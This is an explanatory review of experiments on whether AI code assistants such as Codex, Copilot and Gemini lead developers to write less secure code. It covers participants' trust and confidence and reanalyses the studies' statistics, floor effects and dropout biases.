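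A participant with one year of experience first got JavaScript, so she added "function in c" to her request. The new code worked but left the commas out of its output, so she added "with commas". The next version passed her tests, but it reserved memory for one character too few, some numbers would overflow, and it never checked whether its library calls had succeeded. Experiments that used only C have also found little or no added risk.

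### Confidence and trust

After the tasks, participants rated how far they agreed that their answers were correct and secure, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, assisted participants rated their answers as more secure in all five tasks. As the earlier example with two groups of ten showed, such averages don't show whether the people with insecure code were the confident ones. In the preprint, Perry and colleagues also give separate averages for secure and insecure answers, though the marks there differ slightly from the later ones.

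| Task | Assisted, secure answers | Assisted, insecure answers | Control, secure answers | Control, insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.00 |
| Signing | 5.00 | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| Restricted folder | 3.25 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| SQL | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| C | 3.38 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

On every task, assisted participants with insecure answers were more confident than control participants with insecure answers. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the group averages. In the control group, people with secure answers were more confident than people with insecure ones on all five tasks, though only slightly on the folder task. In the assisted group, people with insecure answers were more confident on encryption, the folder task and C. Those with secure answers were more confident on signing and SQL, but the 5.00 for signing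 comes from the one person in the group who solved that task securely.

The ratings are also fairly mild, with most averages for insecure assisted answers between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". On the SQL task, assisted participants who wrote insecure code leaned slightly towards thinking it was insecure. The control averages for insecure code come from very few people, only two or three for encryption. The pattern across the five tasks is more convincing than any single average, but all of it comes from the same 47 people.

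Assisted participants also rated their trust in the assistant to write secure code. On every task, those with secure answers trusted it less than those with insecure answers. In the revised version, trust on the folder task averaged 1.5 for those with secure answers and 4.0 for those with insecure ones. On signing, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53. The 1.5 is an average of at most four people's ratings, and the 1.0 is one person's rating. In the preprint, the gap on encryption was much smaller, 3.17 against 3.47.

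Participants who distrusted the assistant wrote safer code, but the distrust may not have been the cause. They rated their trust after the work, so some may have trusted the assistant less because they had just found and repaired a flaw in its output. Knowledge of security could also explain both, since a person who knows about symbolic links can write a secure function and can see that the assistant's version is insecure. In either case, telling other users to be more suspicious might do little, because they would still not know what to look for. To find out whether distrust helps, researchers could warn a random half of participants about the assistant and compare the security of the two groups' code.

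Some participants explained why they had trusted the AI assistant. One who knew JavaScript poorly said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did." Another trusted the code because it used library functions, although in the signing task the library was the source of the flaw. A third, who wasn't sure about a property of the key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

### Copying, editing and testing

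Participants sent the assistant 4.6 requests per task on average. Those without security experience copied 25.3% of its outputs on the SQL task, 22.4% on encryption, 15.0% on signing, 5.0% on the folder task and none on the C task. Those with security experience copied much less on SQL (6.7%) and encryption (9.2%), but slightly more on signing (16.7%). A participant who made an average number of requests and copied one output would have a rate of about 22%, so even low rates can mean that many participants used the assistant's code.

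Measuring how much people copied also misses indirect influence. In the preprint, the researchers identified the assistant as the source of a failure to handle symbolic links for 73% of assisted participants, although people copied only about 5% of its outputs on that task. Many must have retyped the assistant's code or adopted its approach.

Perry and colleagues measured how far each final answer was from the closest output the participant had received. They used edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. By this measure, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written, which would be about 27 of the 31 secure answers in the assisted group. Partially secure and insecure answers ranged from near copies to very different code.

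Perry and colleagues take this to suggest that secure answers may need informed changes by the user. The 87% fits that reading, but a large edit distance doesn't prove that a participant edited the assistant's code. Someone who wrote the function from scratch or found it on the web would get the same score as someone who repaired the assistant's code line by line. Edit distances also varied widely among insecure answers, so heavy changes didn't guarantee security.

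Participants who changed the assistant's temperature setting wrote insecure code less often on four tasks. On encryption, 20% of them wrote insecure code, compared with 70% of those who left the setting alone. On the folder task, the figures were 50% and 81%. On signing, nobody's answer was insecure. A different temperature may have produced safer code. However, participants chose whether to change the setting, and the researchers point out that people who are comfortable adjusting a tool may also be better at writing secure code.

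Only 1% of participants' requests mentioned security or safety, and apparently only two people made them. One pasted in C code under the line "make this more secure". Building a new request from the assistant's last answer was far more common, and 29 people did it at least once. Perry and colleagues describe a participant who kept feeding the output back and so kept the signing library that the assistant had chosen at the start. Among requests that led to secure answers, those built from the assistant's previous answer were much rarer.

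### Testing the claim of "significantly less secure"

The significant results on single tasks come from separate tests, and Perry and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests they ran. If an assistant had no effect, about one test in 20 would still give a p-value below 0.05. The outcome also differs by task. It is the share of insecure answers for encryption, the share of fully secure answers for signing, and a single kind of mistake for the folder. Comparing the share of fully secure answers on every task gives p-values of about 0.13 for encryption, 0.04 for signing, 0.17 for the folder, 0.38 for SQL and 0.58 for C. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, raises the p-value for signing to about 0.07.

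The researchers also ran a logistic regression for each task to estimate how the assistant changed the odds of a secure answer, adjusting for whether the person had taken a security class, whether they were a student, and their years of experience. Here they did correct for running five regressions, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02 and so on up to 0.05. The smallest p-value for the assistant was 0.018, on encryption, above its threshold of 0.01. The other four were 0.17 or higher, also above their thresholds. On the C task, the estimated odds of a secure answer were higher with the assistant.

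Another regression pooled the answers to all five tasks. The coefficient for the assistant was −0.63, which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^−0.63, or about 0.53. If a control participant had an even chance of writing a secure answer, a similar participant with the assistant would have a chance of about 35%, which would be a serious loss of security. But the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.28 to 1.02, so the data are compatible with very large harm and, barely, with none.

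The pooled p-value is probably too low, because each person contributed up to five answers. Someone who knows a lot about security is likely to do well on several tasks, so five answers from one person carry less information than answers from five people. Perry and colleagues describe no adjustment for this and appear to have made none. Among the answers that the raters could judge, 46 of 134 assisted answers (34%) and 29 of 58 control answers (50%) were secure, counting partially secure answers as the preprint does. Treating these as answers from 192 different people gives a coefficient of −0.65 with a standard error of 0.32, close to the published values of −0.63 and 0.33. If answers by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error would rise by about 14% and the p-value from 0.056 to about 0.10.

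Most of the evidence for harm comes from the four tasks that didn't use C. On those, 31% of the assisted answers that the raters could judge were secure, compared with 54% of the control answers, and the same simple calculation gives a p-value of about 0.008. The C result may differ because participants never copied the assistant's output on that task. But excluding a task after seeing that it had the opposite result makes the remaining evidence look stronger than it is.

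A result that is not statistically significant is also no evidence that the assistant was harmless. With groups of 33 and 14, a test on a single task has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least around 40 to 45 percentage points. The experiment could easily miss a difference of 20 points, which would be important in practice. A fair summary is that assisted participants wrote less secure code in this sample, and that similar people using the same model on similar Python and SQL tasks probably would too. In a 2023 workshop abstract, Perry and colleagues wrote that assisted participants "wrote less secure code", without the word "significantly".

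Perry and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish how far the assistant influenced an answer, but their preprint partly addresses this by tracing mistakes to their source. For every type of mistake, they attributed at least as many cases to the assistant as to other sources. For example, 30% of assisted participants had an injection flaw that came from the assistant, and 6% had one that did not. Participants therefore accepted flawed code, which is direct evidence of misplaced trust, but they might not have written secure code without the assistant. On the folder task, half the control group wrote insecure functions without one.

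The researchers also say that they would need a larger sample to study subtler effects, such as the influence of a participant's background or native language. They note that most participants were students, and that working developers may know more about security and have more reason to test their code. Later experiments with hired professionals examined this possibility. The researchers add that the interface design and the assistant's response time may also have affected the results. Schneier (2024), in *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, cautioned that the finding applied to the programmers and assistants of the time and might not hold even a few months later.

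## Two experiments in C that found little or no added risk

Two other early experiments set tasks only in C, and neither found a clear loss of security. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) reported that students with an AI assistant made critical security bugs at a rate "no greater than 10%" above the control group's. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2024) found no significant difference between code written with and without GitHub Copilot. Both experiments used assistants built on Codex, the same family of OpenAI models as in the Stanford experiment. Their samples were also small, and their results do not rule out a moderate increase in risk.

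### A shopping list in C

Sandoval and colleagues at New York University recruited 105 students from two software courses and a student chat group. They paid the students $50 each and randomly assigned them to an assisted group or a control group. Only 58 wrote code that the researchers could analyse, 30 in the assisted group and 28 in the control group. Most had used C before, but 30 of the 53 who answered the question had never written a linked list in it.

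A linked list is a chain of records, each holding some data and the memory address of the next record. The students had two weeks to complete a shopping list stored this way by writing 11 functions, such as adding an item, swapping two items, merging duplicates and loading a list from a file. They could search the web but not ask other students, and they did not have to finish everything. The public record of the *Lost at C* data describes the task as deliberately difficult. For example, positions in the list started at one, not at zero as C programmers expect, and functions had to return their results through memory addresses, which are easy to mishandle.

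The assistant used code-cushman-001, a smaller and faster model than the one used at Stanford. When a student stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the assistant suggested up to 64 tokens (about 250 characters) in grey text, which the student could accept with a keystroke. The control group had only the editor's ordinary autocomplete.

Everyone received 11 basic tests and could run them with one command. The researchers withheld another 43 tests, which covered cases such as empty inputs and negative positions. They tested each function separately, using their own working versions of the other ten, so that a broken "add item" function would not make the rest fail.

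For the security audit, three of the researchers spent 60 person-hours reading all the code together, without knowing who had used the assistant. They labelled each bug with its CWE type and called it severe if that type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, or could lead to one that was. They had tried automatic tools first, but CodeQL made too many errors, and a fuzzer could not get past a crash to reach later bugs.

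A second-year student's code shows why the audit was needed. One function had to copy an item's details into a block of memory supplied by the caller, and the student accepted the assistant's version unchanged. It passed the basic tests but did not enforce the 100-character limit defined at the top of the file, so a long item name would overwrite the memory beyond the block.

### Working code and severe bugs

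The figures below come from adding up the counts for each function in the paper's appendix. The percentages are shares of all the functions the students could have written, including those they never attempted.

| | Control (28 students) | Assisted (30 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 169 of 308 (55%) | 228 of 330 (69%) |
| Functions that passed the basic tests | 92 (30%) | 123 (37%) |
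| Severe bugs in functions that compiled | 306 | 443 |
| Severe bugs per compiled function | 1.81 | 1.94 |

The assisted group also did somewhat better on the hidden tests. The preprint *Security Implications of Large Language Model Code Assistants* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the functional differences was statistically significant.

Which group wrote more secure code depends on how bugs are counted. The assisted group had about 7% more severe bugs per function but fewer per line of code, which was the researchers' main measure. The results can differ because the researchers calculated the per-line rate for each student and then averaged the rates, which gives a student who finished two functions as much weight as one who finished all 11. A per-line rate also falls when the same bug appears in longer code.

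The researchers also had Codex write 30 programs with no human involved, giving it up to ten attempts at each function until the code compiled. These programs passed slightly fewer of the basic tests than the assisted students' programs and slightly more of the hidden ones. The team audited five of them, all written by the model the students had used, and found fewer bugs per line than in either group of students' code. Five programs are too few to tell whether Codex or the students write fewer bugs, but there is no sign that the students' review removed many of the assistant's bugs.

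### Where the bugs came from

In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Whether the suggestions were safer than the students' own code depends on how much of the code came from suggestions. If a third had, the two would have been about equally buggy, and if a tenth had, the suggestions would have been far worse.

Sandoval and colleagues traced the history of one bug in more detail, using snapshots of each student's file taken every minute. It concerns how the list stores an item's name:

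```c
new_node->item_name = item_name;          // keeps only the address of the text
new_node->item_name = strdup(item_name);  // makes a copy of the text
```

The first version works until another part of the program frees the memory that holds the name. The list then points to memory that may contain something else. This weakness is called "use after free". For 17 of the 24 assisted students in this analysis, the bug first appeared in a suggestion. The other seven first wrote it themselves, and in most of those cases the assistant then suggested it too, because the model tended to continue in the style of the code already in the file. One student received 20 suggestions containing the bug, accepted ten and handed in a program with five instances of it. Four students wrote the bug without accepting any suggestion that contained it.

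Use after free was more common with the assistant (57 cases in 228 compiled functions) than without it (30 in 169). This is some evidence that the assistant made this particular mistake more common, even though the totals hardly differ. But use after free is only one of several types of mistake, and the researchers picked it partly because a script could easily detect it.

The students' exit questionnaire covered their backgrounds, so the experiment provides no way to compare how secure they thought their code was with what the audit found.

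### What "no greater than 10%" means

An ordinary significance test assumes that the assistant makes no difference, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the assistant is harmless. The preprint had only a non-significant result for bug rates.

For the 2023 version, Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, a method common in drug trials, which starts from the opposite assumption. Let *C* be the average rate of severe bugs without the assistant and *A* the average rate with it. The test assumes that the assistant does real harm,

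*A* ≥ 1.1 × *C*,

and asks whether the data are good enough to reject that. A small sample makes an ordinary test more likely to find "no difference", but it makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass. A team that passes it has positive evidence that any harm is below the margin, which a non-significant difference can't provide.

The 10% margin is relative to the control group's rate of severe bugs, not to the share of programs that are insecure. If control students make 100 severe bugs in a given amount of code, the claim is that assisted students make fewer than 110. The researchers seem to have chosen the margin after seeing the data, because the preprint reported the bug rates but no margin. Ten percent is reasonable, but someone who knows the results can choose a margin that the results will meet.

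The p-value was 0.04 for functions that compiled and 0.06 for functions that also passed the basic tests. The claim therefore meets the usual limit of 0.05 for the first set and narrowly misses it for the second. The second set matters more in practice because, as the researchers pointed out, code that appears to work is more likely to be released.

In the preprint, functions that passed the tests had a 22% lower rate of severe bugs when written with the assistant. If the final figure was similar, a p-value of 0.06 implies a standard error of roughly 21% of the control rate. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 60% fewer severe bugs with the assistant to nearly 20% more.

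The claim also depends on counting bugs per line. Per function, the assisted group's bug rate was 7% higher than the control group's. That is within the margin, but too close to it for a sample of 58 to rule out a true increase of more than 10%. The abstract's conclusion that using language models "does not introduce new security risks" is too broad for this evidence.

### The students who dropped out

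Random assignment made the two groups similar when 105 students signed up, but 47 of them (45%) produced nothing to analyse. The researchers don't report dropouts by group. The final groups were nearly equal in size, so each probably lost a similar number of students, but different kinds of students may have left each group. The instructions told students whether they would get suggestions, and weak programmers may have been more likely to give up if they were told they wouldn't.

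For example, suppose half the students are careful and make 50 severe bugs per 1,000 lines, the other half make 100, and the assistant raises both rates by 20%, to 60 and 120. If equal numbers of careful and careless students finish in the control group, its average is 75. If three quarters of those who finish in the assisted group are careful, its average is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 120, which is also 75, so the comparison would show no harm from the assistant. The opposite error is also possible, as in the earlier example of an assistant that helped weaker programmers finish.

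Excluding functions that did not compile was a second filter, and it removed 45% of the control group's possible functions and 31% of the assisted group's. With a margin of only 10%, a modest imbalance from either filter could change the conclusion. Counting everyone who signed up would not fix this, because students who wrote no code have no bug rate.

### Two problems with and without Copilot

Asare and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Waterloo with 19 graduate students, four undergraduates and two professionals. Nineteen of the 25 had never used Copilot. Each person solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. The easier problem was a sign-in function that checks a user's identifier and password. The harder was a function that carries out the transactions listed in a file and then renames the file. The researchers told participants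 to write secure code and let them use any resource except other AI code generators.

Participants could run a basic test on simple inputs, and the researchers used a hidden advanced test for more complicated ones. Two auditors then independently checked each solution for a fixed list of weaknesses, 11 for the easier problem and 12 for the harder one (13 different kinds in all). Their agreement was almost perfect (kappa 0.96). A solution's score was the percentage of listed weaknesses it avoided. The analysis included only solutions that compiled and passed the basic test.

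| | Easier, with Copilot | Easier, without | Harder, with Copilot | Harder, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions analysed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Median score | 81.8 | 81.8 | 54.2 | 41.7 |
| Mean score | 77.3 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Mean number of weaknesses | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

On average, people using Copilot had 0.4 more weaknesses in the easier problem and 0.8 fewer in the harder one. Neither difference is close to significant (p = 0.44 and p = 0.36). Two of the 18 solutions to the harder problem scored 91.7, far above the rest. Replacing one of those scores with a typical 41.7 would lower the mean of a group of ten by five points. Of the 17 people with usable solutions to both problems, eight scored higher on the one they solved with Copilot and nine on the one they solved without it.

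Everyone worked under both conditions, but nobody solved the same problem twice. Each problem's comparison is therefore between different people, so differences in their skill don't cancel out.

Asare and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Copilot may help with security when a problem is hard. They reason that people who struggle with a problem stop looking for a secure solution and settle for any solution, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. They note in support that participants edited 17% of accepted suggestions on the harder problem, compared with 22% on the easier one. But edit rates varied so much between people that the five-point gap means little, and less editing could equally reflect misplaced trust. The researchers acknowledge that, by the same reasoning, Copilot could harm people who care as much about security as about working code.

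The experiment was not designed to test this. Two volunteers who tried the problems beforehand pointed out how difficult one problem was. The researchers tried to correct this, but the scores and the average time people took (43 minutes against 27) suggest it was still harder than the other. Because there was only one problem at each level, the effect of difficulty can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the problems. The researchers propose a follow-up with several problems of graded difficulty.

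Participants also rated the security of their own solutions, and 58% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. In this small sample, Copilot users were more confident than those without it on the harder problem, and their scores were slightly higher. On the easier problem, confidence had no clear relation to the score.

### Why the three experiments disagree

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues | Asare and colleagues |
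|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 47 (33 assisted) | 58 (30 assisted) | 25, each with and without Copilot |
| Language | Python, JavaScript, C | C | C |
| Task | Five separate short functions | One program with 11 functions | Two longer problems |
| Time allowed | Two hours in all | Two weeks | One hour per problem |
| Tests supplied | None described | 11 basic tests | One basic test per problem |
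| Assistant | Codex (davinci-002) in a separate panel | Codex (cushman-001), completions in the editor | Copilot, completions in the editor |
| Security measure | Whether each answer is secure | Severe bugs per line | Share of listed weaknesses avoided |

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. The confidence interval for the Stanford estimate of harm was wide enough to include a small effect. In the Waterloo study, 95% intervals calculated from the published averages run from about three fewer weaknesses with Copilot to 1.4 more on the harder problem, and from 0.6 fewer to 1.4 more on the easier one. An assistant that made code moderately less secure could have produced all three sets of results.

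Language is the only explanation that any of the three teams tested, and they tested it only partly. Perry and colleagues included a C task to allow a comparison with the New York experiment. Participants who used the assistant wrote less secure code in Python and JavaScript, but the same participants and assistant showed no large difference in C. This fits the idea that C matters. However, the C task was a different problem, and Codex often answered it in another language. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to set the same task in C and in Python.

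Almost everyone makes mistakes in C, which could hide an assistant's effect. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) cautions that his own team's result may be affected, since a high rate of errors common to both groups can hide the difference between them. In his experiment, a missing check for null pointers (addresses that point to nothing) accounted for about half of the control group's severe bugs. At Waterloo, all 18 solutions to the harder problem leaked memory and none contained a use-after-free bug, so neither weakness could show a difference. Sandoval also warns that code no worse than the control group's is not necessarily safe, and that the result could be reversed for a web application, where injection and login flaws are more common.

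The kind of decision that a task requires may matter more than the language. In several of the Stanford tasks, security depended on one choice that the assistant could make for the user, such as which signing library to import, whereas writing a safe linked list takes dozens of small checks. The C problems in the Waterloo experiment also allowed flaws typical of web applications, so they offer a limited test of this idea. On the harder problem, SQL injection appeared in nine of ten solutions with Copilot and seven of eight without. Path traversal appeared in four of ten with Copilot and seven of eight without. The path traversal result is the opposite of what one would expect if assistants were especially harmful for such flaws, but with so few solutions and 13 kinds of weakness, it could easily be chance (p is about 0.07).

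Time and tests seem less likely explanations. The Stanford participants spent 11 to 14 minutes on most tasks and 31 on the C task, less in total than the two hours allowed, so most probably did not run out of time. The tests supplied in the other two experiments checked whether code worked, and many severe bugs remained. Still, none of the researchers varied the time or the tests.

Asare and colleagues consider the assistant the most important difference, since each team evaluated a different tool. A completion of a few lines may be easier to judge than a whole function from a separate panel. But the Stanford participants used the more capable model, so a weaker model can't explain why they did worse. Nobody gave comparable groups the same task with different assistants.

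The studies also measure security differently. At Stanford, a single serious mistake could make an answer insecure. The New York programs had nearly two severe bugs per function, so few in either group would have met that standard, and the comparison would have shown almost nothing. Counting bugs per line detects smaller differences, but it rates a program with one fatal flaw as safer than one with three minor ones. Both teams have published their participants' data, so researchers could examine the effect of scoring without recruiting anyone.

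## Experiments with hired professional developers

Most participants in the early experiments were students. Two teams have since hired freelancers to write security-related code with newer assistants. Jost and colleagues published their results in March 2026, and *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, appeared in July 2026. Neither team found that an assistant made code less secure. But nearly all the programs in both experiments had at least one vulnerability, whether or not the developer had used AI.

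### A website for sharing links

Jost and colleagues recruited participants on Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid them $60 each. Participants had two days to finish a small Python web application on which users keep a list of links to their profiles and other sites. They had to write the code for registering, logging in, adding a link and deleting one, and reported spending 144 minutes on average. Most of the 159 people in the final sample were professional developers, with an average of 6.5 years of programming, but 63 had no security experience.

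One group of 53 worked without AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version, Gemini Advanced, which ran on a different model. Google launched the paid version in 2024, and the researchers don't give the model version for either. They kept the comparison secret from participants because someone in the pilot study had quit after learning they would have to work without AI. Participants believed the study was about how developers program web applications.

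The auditors scored only working programs, giving each one point for each of five weaknesses it avoided. The first two were SQL injection and insecure password storage. The third was cross-site scripting (XSS), where an attacker enters code in place of ordinary text, such as the name of a link, and it runs in other visitors' browsers. The fourth was cross-site request forgery (CSRF), where a different website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as one to delete a link. The fifth was improper input validation, which means accepting data without checking that it has the expected form.

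| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini | Change with Gemini (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 47 of 53 | 41 of 53 | 50 of 53 | |
| Mean security score (of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 | |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% | −21.7 |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% | −10.5 |
| XSS | 79% | 85% | 66% | −3.5 |
| CSRF | 96% | 93% | 96% | −1.5 |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% | +1.0 |

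Password storage improved most. A simple test of that difference alone gives a p-value of about 0.01, and correcting for the five weaknesses examined would raise it close to the 0.05 threshold. The drop in SQL injection could easily be due to chance.

Gemini's code did not always store passwords securely unless developers asked for it. One participant reported that Gemini's first answers saved them in plain text. Its help may therefore have depended on which weaknesses developers already knew about. Nineteen participants mentioned guarding against SQL injection, but only four mentioned CSRF and two XSS. Jost and colleagues conclude that developers knew little about CSRF. The researchers collected the finished code but not the conversations with Gemini, so they could not check whether participants who asked about a weakness were the ones who avoided it.

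### A null result close to the limit

The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate the chance that a program avoided a given weakness, adjusting for programming experience, security experience, self-rated security skill and workload. The estimates were 36% without AI, 42% with free Gemini and 46% with paid Gemini. The difference between paid Gemini and no AI had a p-value of 0.025 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.065 after, and the researchers reported no significant difference between the groups.

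The researchers used Tukey's method because comparing three pairs of groups without a correction carries about a 12% chance of finding a "significant" difference where none exists. This was the right choice for their hypothesis that the three groups differ in some way. A team that had planned from the start to compare only paid Gemini with no AI could have reported the uncorrected p-value of 0.025 and claimed that Gemini makes code more secure.

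The evidence for a benefit is modest on either reading. Before correction, the odds ratio for paid Gemini was 1.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 2.25, which ranges from almost no benefit to a doubling of the odds. Comparing the two mean scores without adjusting for participants' backgrounds gives a p-value of about 0.05, even before correction. Jost and colleagues put the gain at 10 percentage points, with an interval from 5.8 to 14.9. That interval must be too narrow, because it lies well above zero but the p-value they report with it is 0.06.

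The experiment provides better evidence that Gemini did no great harm. For free Gemini, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.88 to 1.93. The pooled Stanford estimate for Codex was 0.53, and an effect of that size would be very hard to reconcile with either interval. The tasks also differed between the studies, so the newer assistant may not explain the difference in results.

Both intervals apply only to working programs, and the free Gemini group produced fewer of those than the other groups. Twelve of its 53 programs failed, compared with three in the paid group, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p is about 0.02). Scoring only working code can therefore bias the comparison. If broken programs get zero points, the means become 1.60 without AI, 1.60 with free Gemini and 2.13 with paid Gemini. Free Gemini's small lead over no AI disappears, while paid Gemini's lead grows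 from 0.45 to 0.53 points. Zero is a harsh score for a program that may have stored passwords properly before failing elsewhere, but the change shows that the result for free Gemini depends on how researchers treat broken code.

The researchers also removed 30 people for breaking the rules on AI use: 7 from the control group, 14 from the free group and 9 from the paid group. The 14 from the free group had used another AI tool or none. If they gave up on Gemini because its answers were poor, the people who stayed were the ones it suited. Participants reported their own tool use, and all but one of the final 159 commonly used AI. Any control participants who secretly used it during the study would have made the groups look more alike. The paper says only that participants were "assigned" to groups, not whether this was random.

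### Experience and confidence

Developers who had programmed for longer wrote somewhat more secure code. The regression table gives an odds ratio of 1.23 for each standard deviation of experience, or about five years (p = 0.011), which would raise a 40% chance of avoiding a weakness to about 45%. The running text gives the odds ratio as 1.43 but describes the increase as 23%, which matches the table. The table's figure is better to use because it comes from the full model.

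Jost and colleagues conclude that experience significantly improves security and that Gemini cannot fully replace it. Their own estimates make this hard to defend, because in the same regression, using paid Gemini had about the same effect as ten extra years of programming. Experience counts as significant and Gemini does not partly because the researchers corrected the comparisons between groups but not the estimate for experience. They also could not assign experience, and people who stay in programming for 15 years may differ from beginners in more than practice.

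Self-rated security skill did not predict the score. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about their ability to write secure software, and the odds ratio for a higher rating was 0.92 (p = 0.35). Having taken a security course or done security work did not help either. Among users of paid Gemini, the 19 people without a security background did better than the 31 with one, averaging 2.68 points against 2.00. The researchers suggest that people with a security background may have been overconfident and paid less attention. One would then expect them to do worse without AI as well, but the control group averaged 1.81 with a security background and 1.80 without. The researchers also suggest that people who knew less relied more on Gemini. The gap may also be due to chance, since the highest average comes from only 19 people.

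Participants in all three groups gave the security of their own solutions similar, fairly high ratings: 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. The researchers did not match each rating to that person's score, but at least 93% of the programs in every group were open to CSRF, so most participants must have written a program with a known flaw.

Users trusted Gemini less to write secure code (4.20 out of 7 for the free version and 4.06 for the paid one) than they trusted it in general (4.85 and 4.76). Trust did not differ significantly between the two versions, although two people said they had trusted the paid version more because it was paid. Forty-one participants said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because they could check them against their own knowledge or other sources. One developer, however, changed a correct suggestion for preventing SQL injection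 because he or she remembered a different syntax, and then found that Gemini had been right.

### Two Java tasks with Copilot

Mousavi and colleagues studied code that relies on security APIs, ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption and login. Developers rarely write these functions themselves, but they can easily call them unsafely. The researchers hired 44 developers with at least a year of Java experience through Freelancer, another website for contract work, and paid each 100 Australian dollars. Participants worked on remote computers that recorded their screens, which allowed the researchers to exclude five others who appeared to have used AI when they should not have.

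Everyone completed two tasks within two hours, one with GitHub Copilot and one without any AI. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and participants could use its chat as well as its completions. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of 11 so that, for each task, half the participants used Copilot and half did that task first. Participants were told that their work would be judged on both correctness and security. As in the Waterloo study, nobody did the same task twice, so each comparison is between two sets of 22 people.

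In the first task, a program had to open an encrypted connection to a server. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and the program has to check that a recognised authority issued the certificate and that it belongs to the server the program wanted to reach. Java's basic socket functions make the first check automatically but leave the second to the programmer:

```java
SSLSocket socket = (SSLSocket) factory.createSocket(host, port);

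// Check that the certificate belongs to this host
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

The program still connects without the last three lines, but an attacker who intercepts the connection can then present a valid certificate for a different site, and the program will accept it. A test that connects to the right server can't detect the omission.

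The second task used OAuth, which lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. Participants' programs had to get permission to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. The user logs in on Google's page, Google sends a code back to the program, and the program exchanges the code for an access token. A secure program adds a random value, called "state", to its request and checks that the same value comes back, which stops an attacker from inserting their own reply. It should also use PKCE, which proves that the program exchanging the code is the one that requested it.

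All 44 connection programs worked, and Copilot users finished in 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes for the others. On the Gmail task, Copilot raised the number of working programs from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22 (p = 0.007 after adjusting for background) and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23.

Two reviewers then independently checked all the working programs, along with those that needed only small repairs, and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.97). They found no fully secure program for either task, with or without Copilot. No connection program checked the server's name. Nineteen of the 22 written without Copilot and 18 of the 22 written with it also allowed an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version. Two people without Copilot and one with it turned off certificate checking altogether. No Gmail program used a state value or PKCE, or properly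 authenticated Google's server. Two written without Copilot also sent data over an unencrypted connection.

### The floor effect

Because all programs failed in both conditions, Mousavi and colleagues suggest that Copilot "did not introduce additional security risk" in their setting. The share of secure programs can't support this, since it was already 0% without Copilot and could not have fallen further (a floor effect). If Copilot had persuaded ten developers to skip a check that they would otherwise have made, their programs would have been counted as insecure either way.

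The experiment could have detected an improvement and did not, but with 22 people per task, it could have missed a small one. Even if 13% of Copilot's users would write a secure program, a sample of 22 would include no one who would about one time in 20.

Counting mistakes avoids part of the problem, because a program that is already insecure can still gain or lose a mistake. The connection programs averaged 1.95 mistakes without Copilot and 1.86 with it. However, nobody made the name check and hardly anyone turned off certificate checking, so most of the variation comes from the protocol version, where the two conditions differed by only one person. In the Gmail programs, the items that everyone failed could not reveal any harm either. The CSRF item in the Gemini experiment had the same weakness, since 96% of the control group's programs were vulnerable.

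A strict scoring key makes a floor effect more likely, because one item that nobody passes is enough to fail every program. Leaving out the protocol version is only a potential weakness, since the program's security then depends on the defaults of the Java version that runs it. The reviewers also marked Gmail programs down for keeping the application's secret key in the code or in an unencrypted file. That item is hard to pass, since a desktop program has to keep the key somewhere on the user's computer. Even if both rules were relaxed, no program in either task would have counted as secure, because every connection program lacked the name check and every Gmail program lacked a state value and PKCE.

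Researchers can often avoid a floor effect by trying out the tasks first. If about half the people without AI write a secure program, an assistant can raise or lower that share. Mousavi and colleagues ran a pilot with six developers, but they used it to improve the instructions, test the equipment and check whether the tasks fitted the time available.

### Confident with or without Copilot

After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. Every program was insecure, so anyone who agreed was overconfident, and the ratings don't need to be matched to individual scores. The counts below come from the published percentages.

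| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, connection task | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Agreed, Gmail task | 14 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Agreed, both tasks | 31 of 44 (70%) | 31 of 44 (70%) |
| Disagreed, both tasks | 8 of 44 (18%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |

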